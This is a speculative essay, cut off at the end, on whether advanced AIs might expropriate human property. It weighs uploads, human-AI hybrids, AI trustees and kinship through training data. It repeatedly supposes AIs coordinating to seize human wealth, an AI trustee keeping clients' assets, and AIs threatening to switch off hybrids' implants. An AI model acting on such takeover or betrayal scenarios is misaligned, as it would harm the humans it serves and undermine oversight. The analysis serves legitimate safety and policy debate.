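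Caplan's calculation also assumes that the risks are independent, so that each generation decides afresh whether to rob humans. Hanson's hope depends on institutions that would last for many generations and make those generations behave alike. Suppose these institutions are equally likely to be sturdy, with no risk at all, or fragile, with a 1 percent risk per generation. The first generation's risk is still 0.5 percent on average. But the total risk is about 32 percent after a hundred generations and about 50 percent after a thousand, when independent risks of 0.5 percent would have reached 99 percent. The total grows more slowly because every peaceful generation makes it more likely that the institutions are sturdy. The risk could also rise over time, for instance if each generation cared less about humans it had never met.

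The same arithmetic applies to the ems themselves. Hanson thinks they could retire comfortably and indefinitely. An em that planned to be retired for 2,500 years of its own time would have to trust a hundred younger generations. If robbing humans gave each of those generations an extra 0.5 percent chance of robbing retired ems, its total risk would be about 39 percent. A long-lived em that cares about its distant future therefore has more reason than a human worker to avoid setting a bad precedent. Even so, a 39 percent risk would not deter it from robbing humans if they owned 90 percent of everything.

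Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that Caplan had read too much reassurance into the book, since "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". He did not dispute the arithmetic. Hanson expects the age of em to last only a year or two of human time and can say little about what would happen to humans after that. Caplan was not satisfied, and asked in a rejoinder on Econlib whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why.

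Hanson and Caplan debated in public in October 2016. Caplan wrote on Econlib afterwards that Hanson had put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30 percent. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 percent. Even so, the figure is awkward for Hanson's retirement argument and is not far from Caplan's own estimate.

Caplan doesn't expect ems to be dangerous in practice, because employers would choose to copy humble workaholics who never complain. Hanson thinks such extreme submissiveness is implausible. If Caplan is right, ems would not rob humans, but they might not defend humans against AIs either, unless their employers told them to.

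### Whose side uploads would take

In an economy with both uploads and AIs, uploads might well side with the AIs because they would need the same chips and electricity and would want similar laws about copying and deletion. AIs could offer to spare every mind that runs on a computer, which would keep Ruth safe as long as they kept the promise. Ruth also couldn't expect to become a biological human again, since the scan destroyed her brain.

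All of Ruth's copies would start out loving her daughter, but the difference in speed would strain the relationship. At 2,500 times human speed, a one-minute phone call would feel like almost 42 hours to Ruth. At five times human speed, it would feel like five minutes, which she could manage with patience. The social ties in Hanson's argument are therefore weakest for very fast uploads, who also pose the greatest risk per human year in Caplan's argument.

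Ruth's pension may be a more dependable reason for her to help. She and the biological pensioners have claims on the same fund, under the same rules. If AIs cancelled the fund's debts to humans, Ruth would have to prove that she was no longer human to keep her pension, after years of collecting it on the ground that she was still the same woman, so she would be safer if nobody raised the question. Her copies have only their wages and could accept the AIs' offer more easily. Uploads who still own property from their human lives are therefore better potential allies than copies who have earned everything since the scan, but the copies would soon outnumber them.

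### If advanced AI comes first

All this may come too late to matter, because brain emulation is far behind AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), nobody has recorded every neuron in any adult animal's brain. The best attempt covered half of a worm's roughly 300 neurons for a few minutes.

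Researchers have made more progress in mapping brains. In September 2026, Google Research and the Janelia research campus published the wiring of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. A human brain has about half a million times as many. Although AI did much of the tracing, the work took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

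A working mind also requires more than a map of the brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, that made a simulated body walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the model can't form memories because its connections don't change with experience. An upload with the same defect couldn't learn that somebody had taken her pension, even if she remembered having one.

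Researchers have run much larger models by guessing most of the details. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports that the simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed and covered about five minutes of brain activity. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many connections as a real one has. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a different kind of project, a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes an AI model that researchers will train on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The model would learn patterns of brain activity without copying anyone's brain neuron by neuron.

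In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put the chance of whole brain emulation by 2064 at about 50 percent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Schons's optimistic estimate is a mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars, though the human one could take another 20 to 50 years. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains. Such an emulation would have no daughter, no pension and no claim to be a particular person, so it would be much easier than Ruth to class with the AIs.

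The 2026 memo forecasts AI that matches human abilities within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, so uploads are unlikely to be part of the economy when AIs first become able to rob humans. They could still follow soon afterwards. The memo estimates that, with help from superintelligent AI, a human upload might take six months if everything went right, and more realistically over a year, because chemical preparation, test animals and scanning all take time. If AIs develop as gradually as Hanson and Assadi hope, rich humans might have years to buy uploads before AIs are ready to rob anyone.

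Buyers could not afford many emulations, because each would need around 20,000 of the GPUs that AI companies use, at a cost of about $40,000 an hour. By the memo's estimates, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, and 1 percent of them could run 20. A strike by 20 uploads would have little effect on AIs, even if all 20 feared they would be expropriated next.

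Distillation, training a smaller neural network to reproduce what the full emulation does, might make uploads cheaper. According to the memo, this could work well for a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but is much less likely to capture how their memories and beliefs develop over years. A distilled Ruth might be cheap enough to become common, but she would be closer to the language model trained on a diary, and the AIs would have less reason to doubt that she was one of them.

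## Human-AI hybrids: people and teams that think partly with AI

A hybrid is a person or team in which human brains do part of the thinking and AI does the rest. Some hybrids might have brain implants linked to an AI. Others might have no implant but let an AI assistant make most of their decisions. A team of humans and AIs that work together for years is also a hybrid. Hybrids could become common long before uploads do, because they don't require scanning or copying anyone's brain.

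Suppose a landlord named Victor asks an AI assistant what rent to charge, whom to vote for and what to write in his mother's birthday card, and always follows its advice. AI does most of Victor's thinking, but everyone would still call him human. His name is also on the deeds to his buildings, so AIs that wanted human property would take his along with everyone else's. His reliance on the assistant might even make this easier, since it might already have his passwords.

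Much the same is true of a law firm run by three people and forty AIs. Its members may be unable to tell who thought of a contract clause, but they can easily list the three humans. The AIs might defend their human colleagues because they rely on them or own the firm jointly with them. Both reasons would hold even if everyone could tell humans from AIs.

An implant could blur the line between humans and AIs by making the AI part of the person, but it would have to do much more than transcribe the person's words.

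### From 1 percent to 99 percent

An accountant, Mei, might have an implant that gradually takes over her brain's work. When the AI does 1 percent of her thinking, it checks her arithmetic. At 50 percent, it stores most of her recent memories and makes her plans, while her brain still supplies most of her likes and fears. At 99 percent, it remembers, plans and speaks for her, and her brain adds little beyond a fondness for her sister. The implant differs from an upload because it replaces the workings of Mei's brain with an AI's instead of reproducing them.

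Mei is clearly human at the start, and it is hard to believe that any single step turns her into an AI. Philosophers call this the sorites problem, after the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, yet someone who keeps taking grains ends up with no heap. Applied to Mei, the argument is:

1. A person is human if AI does none of her thinking.
2. If she is human when AI does *n* percent of it, she is still human at *n* + 1 percent.
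3. She is therefore human when AI does all of it.

The conclusion is absurd, since it would make an ordinary AI human. The argument also works in reverse. If something that is all AI is not human, and one percent never makes the difference, then Mei wasn't human before she got the implant. The second step must fail somewhere, although nobody can say where. Some philosophers think there is an exact cutoff that people cannot discover, while others think the meaning of "human" doesn't settle the cases in the middle.

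Either way, both ends of the range are clear. Reasonable people might put the cut-off at 20, 50 or 80 percent, but all of these make Mei human at 0 percent and an AI at 100 percent. A case is clear if every reasonable cut-off classifies it the same way, so Mei's sister, who has no implant, is clearly human. The sorites problem therefore doesn't stop AIs from identifying humans to rob, and could only make hybrids worry about where the robbery would stop.

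How far that worry spreads depends on how likely AIs are to keep expanding the group they rob. Suppose they first rob everyone for whom AI does less than 10 percent of the thinking. After each robbery, there is some chance that they raise the limit by ten percentage points and rob again. It would take one increase for them to reach a hybrid that does 15 percent of its thinking with AI, and nine to reach one that does 95 percent.

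| Share of thinking that AI does | Further steps needed | Risk if each step has a 50% chance | Risk if each step has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 55% | 5 | 3% | 59% |
| 95% | 9 | 0.2% | 39% |
| 100% | never reached | 0% | 0% |

Only hybrids near the first cut-off face much risk, unless each robbery makes the next almost certain. An AI with no human part faces no risk from this process, however far the cut-off rises.

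A gradual series of minds also has to exist outside thought experiments. If nobody falls between 5 and 95 percent, AIs can put the cut-off anywhere in that gap without changing how anyone is sorted. Blurring the line would take many people like Mei, spread across the whole range, who have enough wealth or power for AIs to care what they think.

### Upgrading humans to keep up

More people would think partly with AI if humans needed AI parts to stay useful and could get them. Filan expected brains to be harder to upgrade than AIs, but Assadi thought upgrading humans didn't need to be as easy.

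Filan and Assadi discussed whether AIs might discover a way of coordinating as far beyond human language as language is beyond animal calls. Filan's best example was the ability to run accurate simulations of other minds. Assadi saw how this could be useful before starting a business with someone, since you could test a simulation of them in a thousand situations to see whether they would defraud you.

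Filan expected such simulations to be much cheaper with AIs than with human minds. Assadi answered that this might be a reason not to employ humans, but was not enough to exclude them from the property system, because so much capital was at stake. A human with a large fortune could be worth dealing with even if every deal cost more to check, so an upgrade might only need to make her a tolerable business partner.

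But if Mei can take part only because her implant handles the negotiations, the other AIs may not need Mei herself. They could offer the implant's AI a better deal without her. Her brain could also make her harder to trust than an ordinary AI, since it would be the one part of her that nobody could easily inspect or simulate. Upgrades would protect Mei best if her own brain still contributed something valuable, or if the AI part were loyal to her. They would do less to protect her sister, who might not want an implant or be able to afford one.

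### What brain implants can do in 2026

Real implants are far from matching Mei's. A brain-computer interface records brain activity and translates it into commands for a machine, and very few people have one. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites one count of 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and a broader count of 214 patients. A 2025 review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, identified 80 users worldwide.

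Neuralink, the brain-implant company Elon Musk founded in 2016, had 21 trial participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). It had more than 30 by November, when US regulators let it begin LINK, a later-stage trial whose results could support an application to sell the implant. The implant is still experimental, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. It lets paralysed people control computers but doesn't restore movement or natural speech.

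Other electronic brain implants are much more common. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 244,000 people have benefited from deep brain stimulation, a treatment for conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Nobody doubts that these patients are human, so having electronics in the brain is not enough to make someone a borderline case.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in a part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting. Language-modelling software then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of about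 125,000.

Over nearly two years, the man used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours while keeping a full-time job. He produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute. He could correct each sentence before rating its accuracy by a strict standard. The software got 53 percent of his sentences exactly right, he corrected another 13 percent, and he marked 26 percent as mostly correct.

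The software had plainly added something he didn't mean, but he knew what he had meant and could tell the sentence was wrong. The AI was guessing at his words while he did the thinking, so in Mei's terms he is close to 0 percent.

Other developers have reported similar abilities. In October 2026 Neuralink said that a participant had reached 75 words a minute within a week, with about one word in seventeen wrong, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). Neuralink plans to enrol about six people in the study, mainly to check the implant's safety. In September Paradromics announced that its first participant had used an implant to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren on the phone.

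These links carry very little information. Picking one word from 125,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, so 56 and 75 words a minute amount to at most 16 and 21 bits per second. The man in Card and colleagues' study controlled a cursor at 2.9 bits per second. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second on the company's own benchmark. By comparison, some 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. An AI that shared Mei's memories and plans from moment to moment would probably need a connection with far more capacity than any current implant offers.

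It would also need to send information into the brain, whereas most current interfaces only read information out. Xing and colleagues describe five people who received electrical stimulation through implants over two to ten years. The stimulation produced sensations of touch, which are useful for controlling a robotic hand but very different from an AI's memories or opinions.

Some developers want to go further. Neuralink says it hopes to help patients today and "unlock human potential tomorrow". Vance writes in *The Merge* that Musk thinks Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive the company's implant, points to a future in which humans and machines become one. But Arbaugh's implant lets him move a cursor. No present device creates a borderline case, and Victor, who has no implant, has handed over far more of his thinking than any of these patients.

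### Whether hybrids would defend other humans

If people like Mei ever exist, other humans will want to know whose side they are on. Mei has good reasons to help her sister. They grew up together and may jointly own their parents' house. Unlike an upload, Mei still has a living body, so she needs food, clean air and somewhere to live. If AIs took over the farmland to build data centres, she would go hungry too.

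AIs could tempt Mei, as they might uploads, by offering to let her keep her property if she agreed that people without implants are the real humans. Societies that divided people by ancestry sometimes made similar offers to people of mixed descent. Mei might accept even if she loved her sister, especially if she could support her sister afterwards from her savings.

Whether she should trust the offer depends on how much hybrids own. Suppose humans, including hybrids, hold 5 percent of all wealth, and the richest tenth of them, who own three quarters of that share, buy implants. Sparing these hybrids would leave only 1.25 percent for the AIs to take. If the robbery frightened investors enough to destroy 2 percent of the AIs' wealth, the AIs would lose more than they gained unless they robbed the hybrids too. Rich hybrids should therefore be suspicious of any promise to spare them. Hybrids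 with little property could trust the promise more, because breaking it would gain the AIs almost nothing.

Even hybrids who wanted to resist might struggle to do so. Xing and colleagues mention a woman in Utrecht whose implant was her only way to start a conversation for more than three years. After seven and a half years she had to stop using it because she could no longer control it reliably, although nobody found a technical fault. Someone who kept half her memories in an implant would depend on it even more. If AIs ran its software, they could threaten to switch the implant off, which might frighten her more than losing her savings.

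The AIs might also be able to listen in on hybrids. The man in Card and colleagues' study can turn on a privacy mode when he doesn't want the system to record his data. Hybrids without a privacy mode they could trust would struggle to plan resistance in secret, while the AIs could plan the expropriation among themselves.

A larger AI part would make Mei more capable, but it might also change what she wants. If she were 99 percent AI, the AI in her implant would make nearly all of her decisions, and it might care no more about her sister than any other AI would. Her sister would be safer with an ally who is 20 or 30 percent AI, has plenty of property to lose, and owns an implant that nobody else can switch off.

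## AI trustees: property that AIs hold for humans

Even if AIs could tell every human from every AI, they might struggle to take only human property. In a very rich economy, most humans would leave their wealth with an AI trustee, an AI that holds or manages property for the benefit of humans. Their savings would then be mixed with the AIs' own fees, loans and shares, so taking the savings could hurt AIs too.

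### How a trust divides ownership

Suppose AIs can legally own property, and Nora, a retired dentist, puts $10 million into a trust. This splits ownership in two. The trustee gets legal title, which is formal ownership and control, so the account is in its name and it decides what to buy and sell. Nora has the beneficial interest, which is the right to what the money yields. A bank that deals with the trustee may never hear of her.

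Giving trustees so much control would be reckless if they had no duties. *AI and trusteeship* (Brown, 2025) sets out their main duties in English law. Trustees must take reasonable care of the assets, keep accounts and treat beneficiaries even-handedly. They must also be loyal to the beneficiaries, so they may not profit from their position. Courts apply this duty strictly. In a 1726 case, a landlord refused to renew a child's lease of a market, so the child's trustee took the lease himself. The court made him give the child the profits, even though the child could not have had the lease.

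These duties protect Nora only if somebody can enforce them. *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (Crawford, 2026) argues that trusts traditionally needed identifiable beneficiaries for this reason, because somebody with a legal claim had to keep watch on the trustee. If AIs took away humans' right to sue, Nora would have no way to make the trustee pay her, even if every word of her trust stayed the same.

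### Who loses if Nora's claim disappears

Nora's AI trustee runs her money as a fund, which owns half the shares in a shipping firm. AIs own the other half. The firm has ships worth $50 million and owes $30 million to AI lenders, so its shares are worth $20 million and Nora's half is worth $10 million. The trustee charges 1 percent of that a year, or $100,000.

AIs could rob Nora in several ways, with very different effects on one another. The table gives gains and losses in millions of dollars.

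| What the AIs do | Nora | AI trustee | AI co-owners | AI lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the trustee keep the fund | −10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancel the fund's shares | −10 | loses its fee | +10 | 0 |
| Take half the ships | −10 | loses its fee | −10 | −5 |

Taking half the ships leaves the firm with $25 million of ships and $30 million of debt. Its shares become worthless and its lenders lose $5 million, so other AIs bear $15 million of the $25 million loss. Entangled ownership therefore protects Nora well against robbers who seize the ships, but more careful robbers would spare the other AIs by cancelling only her claim.

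Even a careful robbery might frighten the firm's customers and suppliers. Co-owners who gain Nora's half of the firm still profit unless the fleet loses more than 20 percent of its value. The lenders gain nothing from her shares, and they lose money if the fleet's value falls by more than 40 percent. So AIs that lend to mixed firms have more reason to defend human shareholders than AIs that own shares alongside them do, unless the robbers buy the lenders off.

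Nora's own debts would give AIs a more direct stake in her property. If she had borrowed $4 million from an AI bank against her interest in the fund, cancelling that interest could cost the bank the whole loan. The robbers could repay the bank from the proceeds, but they would then keep only $6 million. Robbers who repaid the AIs would gain little from humans who owe AIs nearly as much as they own, but those humans also have little to protect.

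AI co-owners might also want human shareholders to keep their votes. Suppose humans own 40 percent of a firm, one AI owns 35 percent and another owns 25 percent, so that nobody has a majority. If the AIs cancel the humans' shares, the larger AI owner has 58 percent and can outvote the smaller one. The smaller owner's stake rises to 42 percent, but it might prefer to hold 25 percent of a firm that nobody controls.

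Courts already recognise that control of a company is worth money. Brown describes a 1987 English case about a will that left 46 eightieths of a hotel company's shares to one person and most of the rest to five others. The heir to the 46 eightieths asked for the shares themselves, but the court refused because a controlling block would have been worth more than 46 eightieths of the total. The trustee had to sell the shares on the open market instead. An AI that fears a stronger co-owner would have a similar reason to care who gets the humans' shares, even if it never doubted who was human.

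### Contracts that AIs would need too

The firm's lenders and Nora both rely on somebody keeping a promise. *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (Hanson, 2012) bases a defence of human property on this shared interest in promises being kept. The paper replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who feared that superintelligent machines might compete with humans for resources or ignore human values. Hanson thinks these are ordinary conflicts between generations, like those between workers and retirees.

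Hanson therefore recommends strongly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, under simple rules that apply to everyone. Over time, this enforcement would become so embedded in legal practice that later generations would be afraid to end it, because other contracts might stop being honored too. If the same law makes the trustee pay Nora and the shipping firm pay its lenders, a court that releases the trustee has to explain why the firm must still pay.

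In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson repeats the advice to share institutions and adds that people should make the difference between "them" and "us" less noticeable. Nora would be wise to sign the same retirement contract as an ageing AI, with no clause that mentions humans. AIs could still pass a law voiding all payments to humans, but they would have to add an exception to a rule that had none, and the ageing AI could wonder whether a later exception would void its own payments.

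One of Hanson's examples suggests that contract law can survive such exceptions. Courts enforce few of the terms by which dead people try to control the living, out of distaste for "dead hands". Everyone expects to die, yet this exception has not undermined other contracts. People may tolerate it because most of them inherit before they leave an inheritance, so they also benefit from it. AIs that voided payments to humans would benefit too, and few of them would expect to become human and lose payments themselves.

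Hanson concedes that crime, fraud, taxes and hyperinflation sometimes eat into retirement promises. A reader of the blog post thought a little hyperinflation could wipe out all inherited wealth. That is a real danger for a pension fixed in dollars, but not for Nora, who owns shares. If the dollar lost half its value, the ships would keep their real value, while the firm's debt would shrink from $30 million to $15 million in pre-inflation dollars. In the same dollars, Nora's shares would rise from $10 million to $17.5 million, at the AI lenders' expense. Inflation is therefore a poor way to rob humans who own shares or land.

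### A list of the humans to stop paying

A well-run trust makes it easy to rob humans without affecting anyone else. English trustees must keep accounts whatever the trust document says, so an AI trustee has a record of what it owes to whom. AIs could leave every title, share and loan in place and order trustees to stop paying the humans in their records. Ships would keep sailing and lenders would still get their interest, so this would be far less disruptive than the Bolsheviks' seizure of working factories.

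The robbers could cancel humans' claims without knowing how much of the property belonged to humans. Suppose a trust lets its trustee decide each year how to divide the income between Nora's grandchildren and her AI assistant. Nobody can say what fraction of the trust belongs to humans, but the trustee can still cut off the grandchildren and pay the assistant everything.

Humans might try to hide their claims. FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum* describes a "perpetually silent" trust, which waives all disclosure to beneficiaries. Outsiders might struggle to discover whom such a trust was for. But the trustee still knows who the beneficiaries are, and beneficiaries who receive no information can't tell whether the trustee is cheating them. If Nora used such a trust to hide her claim from most AIs, she would depend on the honesty of the AI trustee.

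An AI trustee could keep the money it manages for a human. It already has legal title and control, so it would not need to use force. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), which discusses AIs managing a family's property, warns that the difference between managing someone else's property and owning property can quickly disappear in practice.

This kind of theft is harder to undo when the assets are digital. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes legislation that presumes an asset belongs to whoever can start a transfer, which in Nora's case would be the trustee. Under the US Uniform Commercial Code's rules for digital assets, certain buyers also take an asset free of other people's claims to it. If the trustee sold Nora's digital assets to such a buyer, she could sue the trustee but could not get the assets back from the buyer.

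Unclear ownership may therefore help a dishonest trustee. If Nora cannot prove which assets her trustee holds for her, the trustee can claim them as its own. Unclear ownership protects her against outsiders only if her trustee is honest.

### Why a trustee might keep paying

A trustee that steals from some clients may lose the others. Suppose an AI manages $1 billion for a fee of 1 percent a year, and that its future fees are worth 20 times the annual amount, or $200 million. Human clients own $50 million of the total. If the AI steals their money, it loses their future fees, worth $10 million, and gains $40 million overall. The future fees from its AI clients are worth $190 million, so the theft is profitable unless the AI also loses more than about a fifth of that business.

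If humans own half of the $1 billion that an AI trustee holds, the trustee gains $400 million by robbing them. Its AI clients' fees are worth only $100 million, so it would profit even if all those clients left. Humans are safer with a trustee that works mostly for AIs than with one that specialises in humans.

AI clients would leave only if the theft made them doubt the trustee. They should doubt it if it had secretly broken the law. But if AIs had already passed a law cancelling every debt to a human, the trustee could legally keep the money, and its AI clients would learn little about its honesty. Reputation is therefore a better defence against one dishonest trustee than against expropriation that most AIs support. The clients most likely to object would be old AIs whose savings were in the same fund as Nora's, on the same terms.

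A trustee might also keep paying because it wants to serve Nora. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers use fiduciary duties of loyalty, like those of human trustees, in alignment, the effort to make AIs act as people intend. The law firm McGuireWoods discusses a more personal version in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (2025), in which an AI is trained on the wishes of the person who set up the trust so that it makes the decisions that person would have made.

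Besides refusing to rob Nora, a trustee like this might defend her against other AIs. If such trustees managed a third of the world's wealth, anyone planning to rob humans would have to defeat them or win them over. But this protection comes from the trustees' loyalty, so it would work just as well if every asset were labeled as human-owned or AI-owned.

Filan raised a similar point about property rights in general. Assadi had suggested that companies would still build AIs entitled to wages, because they could train those AIs to hand over much of their earnings. Filan replied that property rights matter much less if developers can make AIs do that. Assadi agreed that the proposal would be pointless if AIs were certain to stay loyal forever, but expected their values to drift as some kinds of AI spread and others disappeared. Human safety would then gradually come to depend on property rights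 instead of the AIs' loyalty.

The drift in AIs' values is especially dangerous for trusts, because humans would hand over title while their trustees were loyal, and the trustees would still have it after their values had changed. Nora could reduce the risk by keeping title herself and letting an AI manage the money under a contract she could cancel, if she could still judge its work.

### What the law allows in 2026

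No AI could be Nora's trustee under current law in England or Ontario, because an AI is not a legal person, an entity that can have rights and duties of its own. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (Chesterman, 2020) explains that legal personality usually lets a corporation own property, borrow, make contracts, and sue or be sued.

Brown finds that English trustees cannot formally delegate their decisions to an AI either, because the law assumes that delegates, like trustees, are legal persons. An AI's recommendations don't count as the "proper advice" that trustees must take before investing. Trustees may use AI for operational work such as keeping records, but they remain responsible for the results. Brown wants to keep it that way but reports that others disagree. Anselmo Reyes, for example, thinks an AI could become an acceptable trustee with human "protectors"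 to assist it.

Similarly, according to Hull & Hull's *Robo-Executor* (2026), an AI cannot administer an estate as its trustee in Ontario, because the province's general definition of a "person" covers humans and corporations but not AI systems. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that AIs are not legal persons in the United States and that four states have banned them from becoming so. The Ohio General Assembly's bill *H. B. No. 469* would stop AIs from holding title to any property and would attribute all assets associated with an AI to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

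AIs already manage money that they cannot own. Brown cites a 2024 Bank of England report that found British financial firms commonly use AI for trading and managing portfolios. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, notes that software makes trades and negotiates digital contracts. When the software makes a mistake, the law treats it as an extension of its user, so the mistake binds the user much as a slip of the pen would.

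Some trusts can give an AI considerable freedom. FFI Practitioner describes one in which a trust company holds title and a separate director makes the investment decisions. The director uses an AI platform that moves money between assets without anyone reviewing each decision. This arrangement is lawful in several jurisdictions, according to FFI Practitioner, and the director need not owe the beneficiaries a trustee's duties.

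AI agents also use blockchains, shared digital ledgers on which whoever has the right cryptographic key can move an asset. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) considers agents that hold assets there and vote on how a project should be run, and notes that no current standard can reliably tell AI voters from human ones. A ledger like this might hide human owners much better than a trustee's accounts would, but an AI that manages assets for a human would still have information about that human.

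The current legal arrangement is the reverse of Nora's trust. Humans and companies hold title, and AIs increasingly make the decisions. An AI that owns nothing has no reason to fear being expropriated after humans are. Assadi's proposal would change this, and so would Salib and Goldstein's.

Companies might offer another way for AIs to control wealth. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm said it had appointed a program called Vital to its board, but later conceded Vital had only been treated as an observer. Chesterman's 2020 article also describes a more serious idea from the legal scholar Shawn Bayern. A person could form an American limited liability company, add an AI as a member and then resign, leaving the company with no human members. Chesterman thinks this requires a "somewhat tortured" reading of the law. AI Frontiers notes that the state bans do not address whether AIs can run a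 corporation.

If such companies became common, some assets would be borderline cases. Suppose one of them buys a ship with money from a human who has since died, and an AI has run it ever since. People could reasonably disagree about whether the ship is human property, but the company would legally own it and no living human would have a claim to it. The doubt would worry the AI, but it would protect what humans still owned only if it led the AI to oppose the whole robbery.

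### When humans hold property for AIs

Until the law lets AIs own property, an AI that wants savings may need a human to hold the money. Roman slaves had a somewhat similar arrangement, called *peculium*. A slave could run a fund or a business almost as if it were his own, though his master legally owned it. In a 2026 chapter, Chesterman reports that some scholars see this as a model for AIs.

Trust law may already allow something close to it. Crawford thinks the law most likely permits trusts for the perpetual maintenance of AI companions. Suppose Nora holds $2 million in her own name to pay for the computers that run her AI companion of thirty years. If AIs confiscate everything registered to a human, her companion loses the money for its upkeep.

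Human and AI property mix more thoroughly when humans hold property for AIs than when AIs hold it for humans. An AI trustee's accounts would show robbers which humans to stop paying, whereas a register that names a human owner doesn't show that some of the money is for an AI. The robbers could offer to spare money that humans held for AIs, but they would then have to check every human who claimed to hold some, and AIs that had kept their savings secret would have to reveal them.

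Nora might therefore be safer holding money for AIs than letting AIs hold hers. But her companion would need her to hold its money only while it couldn't own the money itself. Once it could, it might move its savings into its own name, probably before joining any plan to rob humans.

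## AIs trained on human data: does descent make them part of the human group?

Whether Nora's companion would join such a plan might depend on whether it thought of humans as its own people. It learned most of what it knows from them. Developers make a language model by training a network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of which people wrote. They then have people rate its answers and train it further to give more of the answers people like.

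A model trained this way can speak human languages, reason with human concepts and apply human norms. The companion understands what a deed is and why people object to burglary. But it has no body, no family and no legal past, such as a registered birth or an inheritance. An upload such as Ruth takes over one person's memories and claims, whereas the companion has picked up habits of thought from millions of people without being related to any of them.

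One of those habits is dividing the world into "us" and "them". For *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 language models write 2,000 sentences each that began with "We are" or "They are". Among the 56 models that could simply continue the phrase, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 percent higher after "They are". In human writing from the web, the corresponding figures were 68 and 70 percent.

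Further training on posts by American Republicans and Democrats raised one gap from 86 to 361 percent and the other from 83 to 550 percent in one set of models. In a test on one small model, leaving out the posts that praised the writer's side or attacked the other brought the gaps back to about their original size or below. Developers can therefore make a model take sides more or less strongly. But a sentence that starts with "We are" doesn't show whom the model includes in "we".

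### Resembling humans and siding with them

People who call AIs humanity's children could mean that AIs resemble humans in how they think and talk, or that AIs identify with humans and say "we" when they discuss humanity. They could also mean that AIs would count humans as insiders when property is at stake, so that taking a person's savings would seem to them like robbing one of their own. Resemblance and identification aren't enough to protect people's property, because a burglar resembles his victims and thinks of himself as human but still robs them.

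Kinship would protect Nora only if AIs counted her as an insider. Those AIs might leave her savings alone even if they had no fear of losing their own next. Kinship could make her companion fear for its own savings only if other AIs thought it was human enough to have its savings taken too.

### The case for kinship

Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, asks how people today could influence a distant future in which robots do nearly all the work. For billions of years, the most common way to influence the future has been to leave descendants. Hanson thinks this works because the world adapts to what is already in it, which makes it better suited to more things of the same kind. Machines could therefore carry on something of humanity if they gradually took over the roles humans now have in firms, professions and cities.

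Hanson expects uploads to preserve much more of human society than ordinary robots would. Robots might differ so much from people that whole industries would be worth reorganising around them, and the best guide to their society might be today's large software systems. Language models fall somewhere between the two. They are software built without brain scans, but they are trained on human data and can take over a person's job, using the same inbox and working with the same colleagues.

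Assadi is more impressed by AIs' values, writing that most frontier models seem to have values "vastly more similar to my own than ...", and that no politician's moral reasoning seems as good as that of Claude, Anthropic's model. In the interview, Assadi added that Claude loves humans somewhat as people love dogs, and that AIs will probably love humans this way at least at first. Filan answered that Claude resembles the social circle the two of them belong to, and that its love of humans is weak evidence about Grok or Gemini. Assadi accepted this, but thought Claude was at least proof that developers know how to make such a model.

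Assadi's comparison complicates the kinship argument. If membership in the group depended on shared values, the group would include Claude and exclude many humans. An AI that used this test might leave Assadi's property alone but expropriate people nearby who have different values.

Like Assadi, Hanson doesn't rely on shared values to keep property safe. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that people live in peace with foreigners through trade, contracts, law and treaties. Foreigners need only be similar enough to know what behaviour to expect and to speak a language that somebody can translate. Training on human text gives AIs this much similarity, which may be the most useful thing descent provides.

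Closer resemblance could even do harm. Hanson points out in the Overcoming Bias post that someone who wants a sea view should hope that richer people prefer mountains. An AI that learned its tastes from human writing might want the same beach as Nora and compete with her for it.

### Whether it is prejudice to fear AIs

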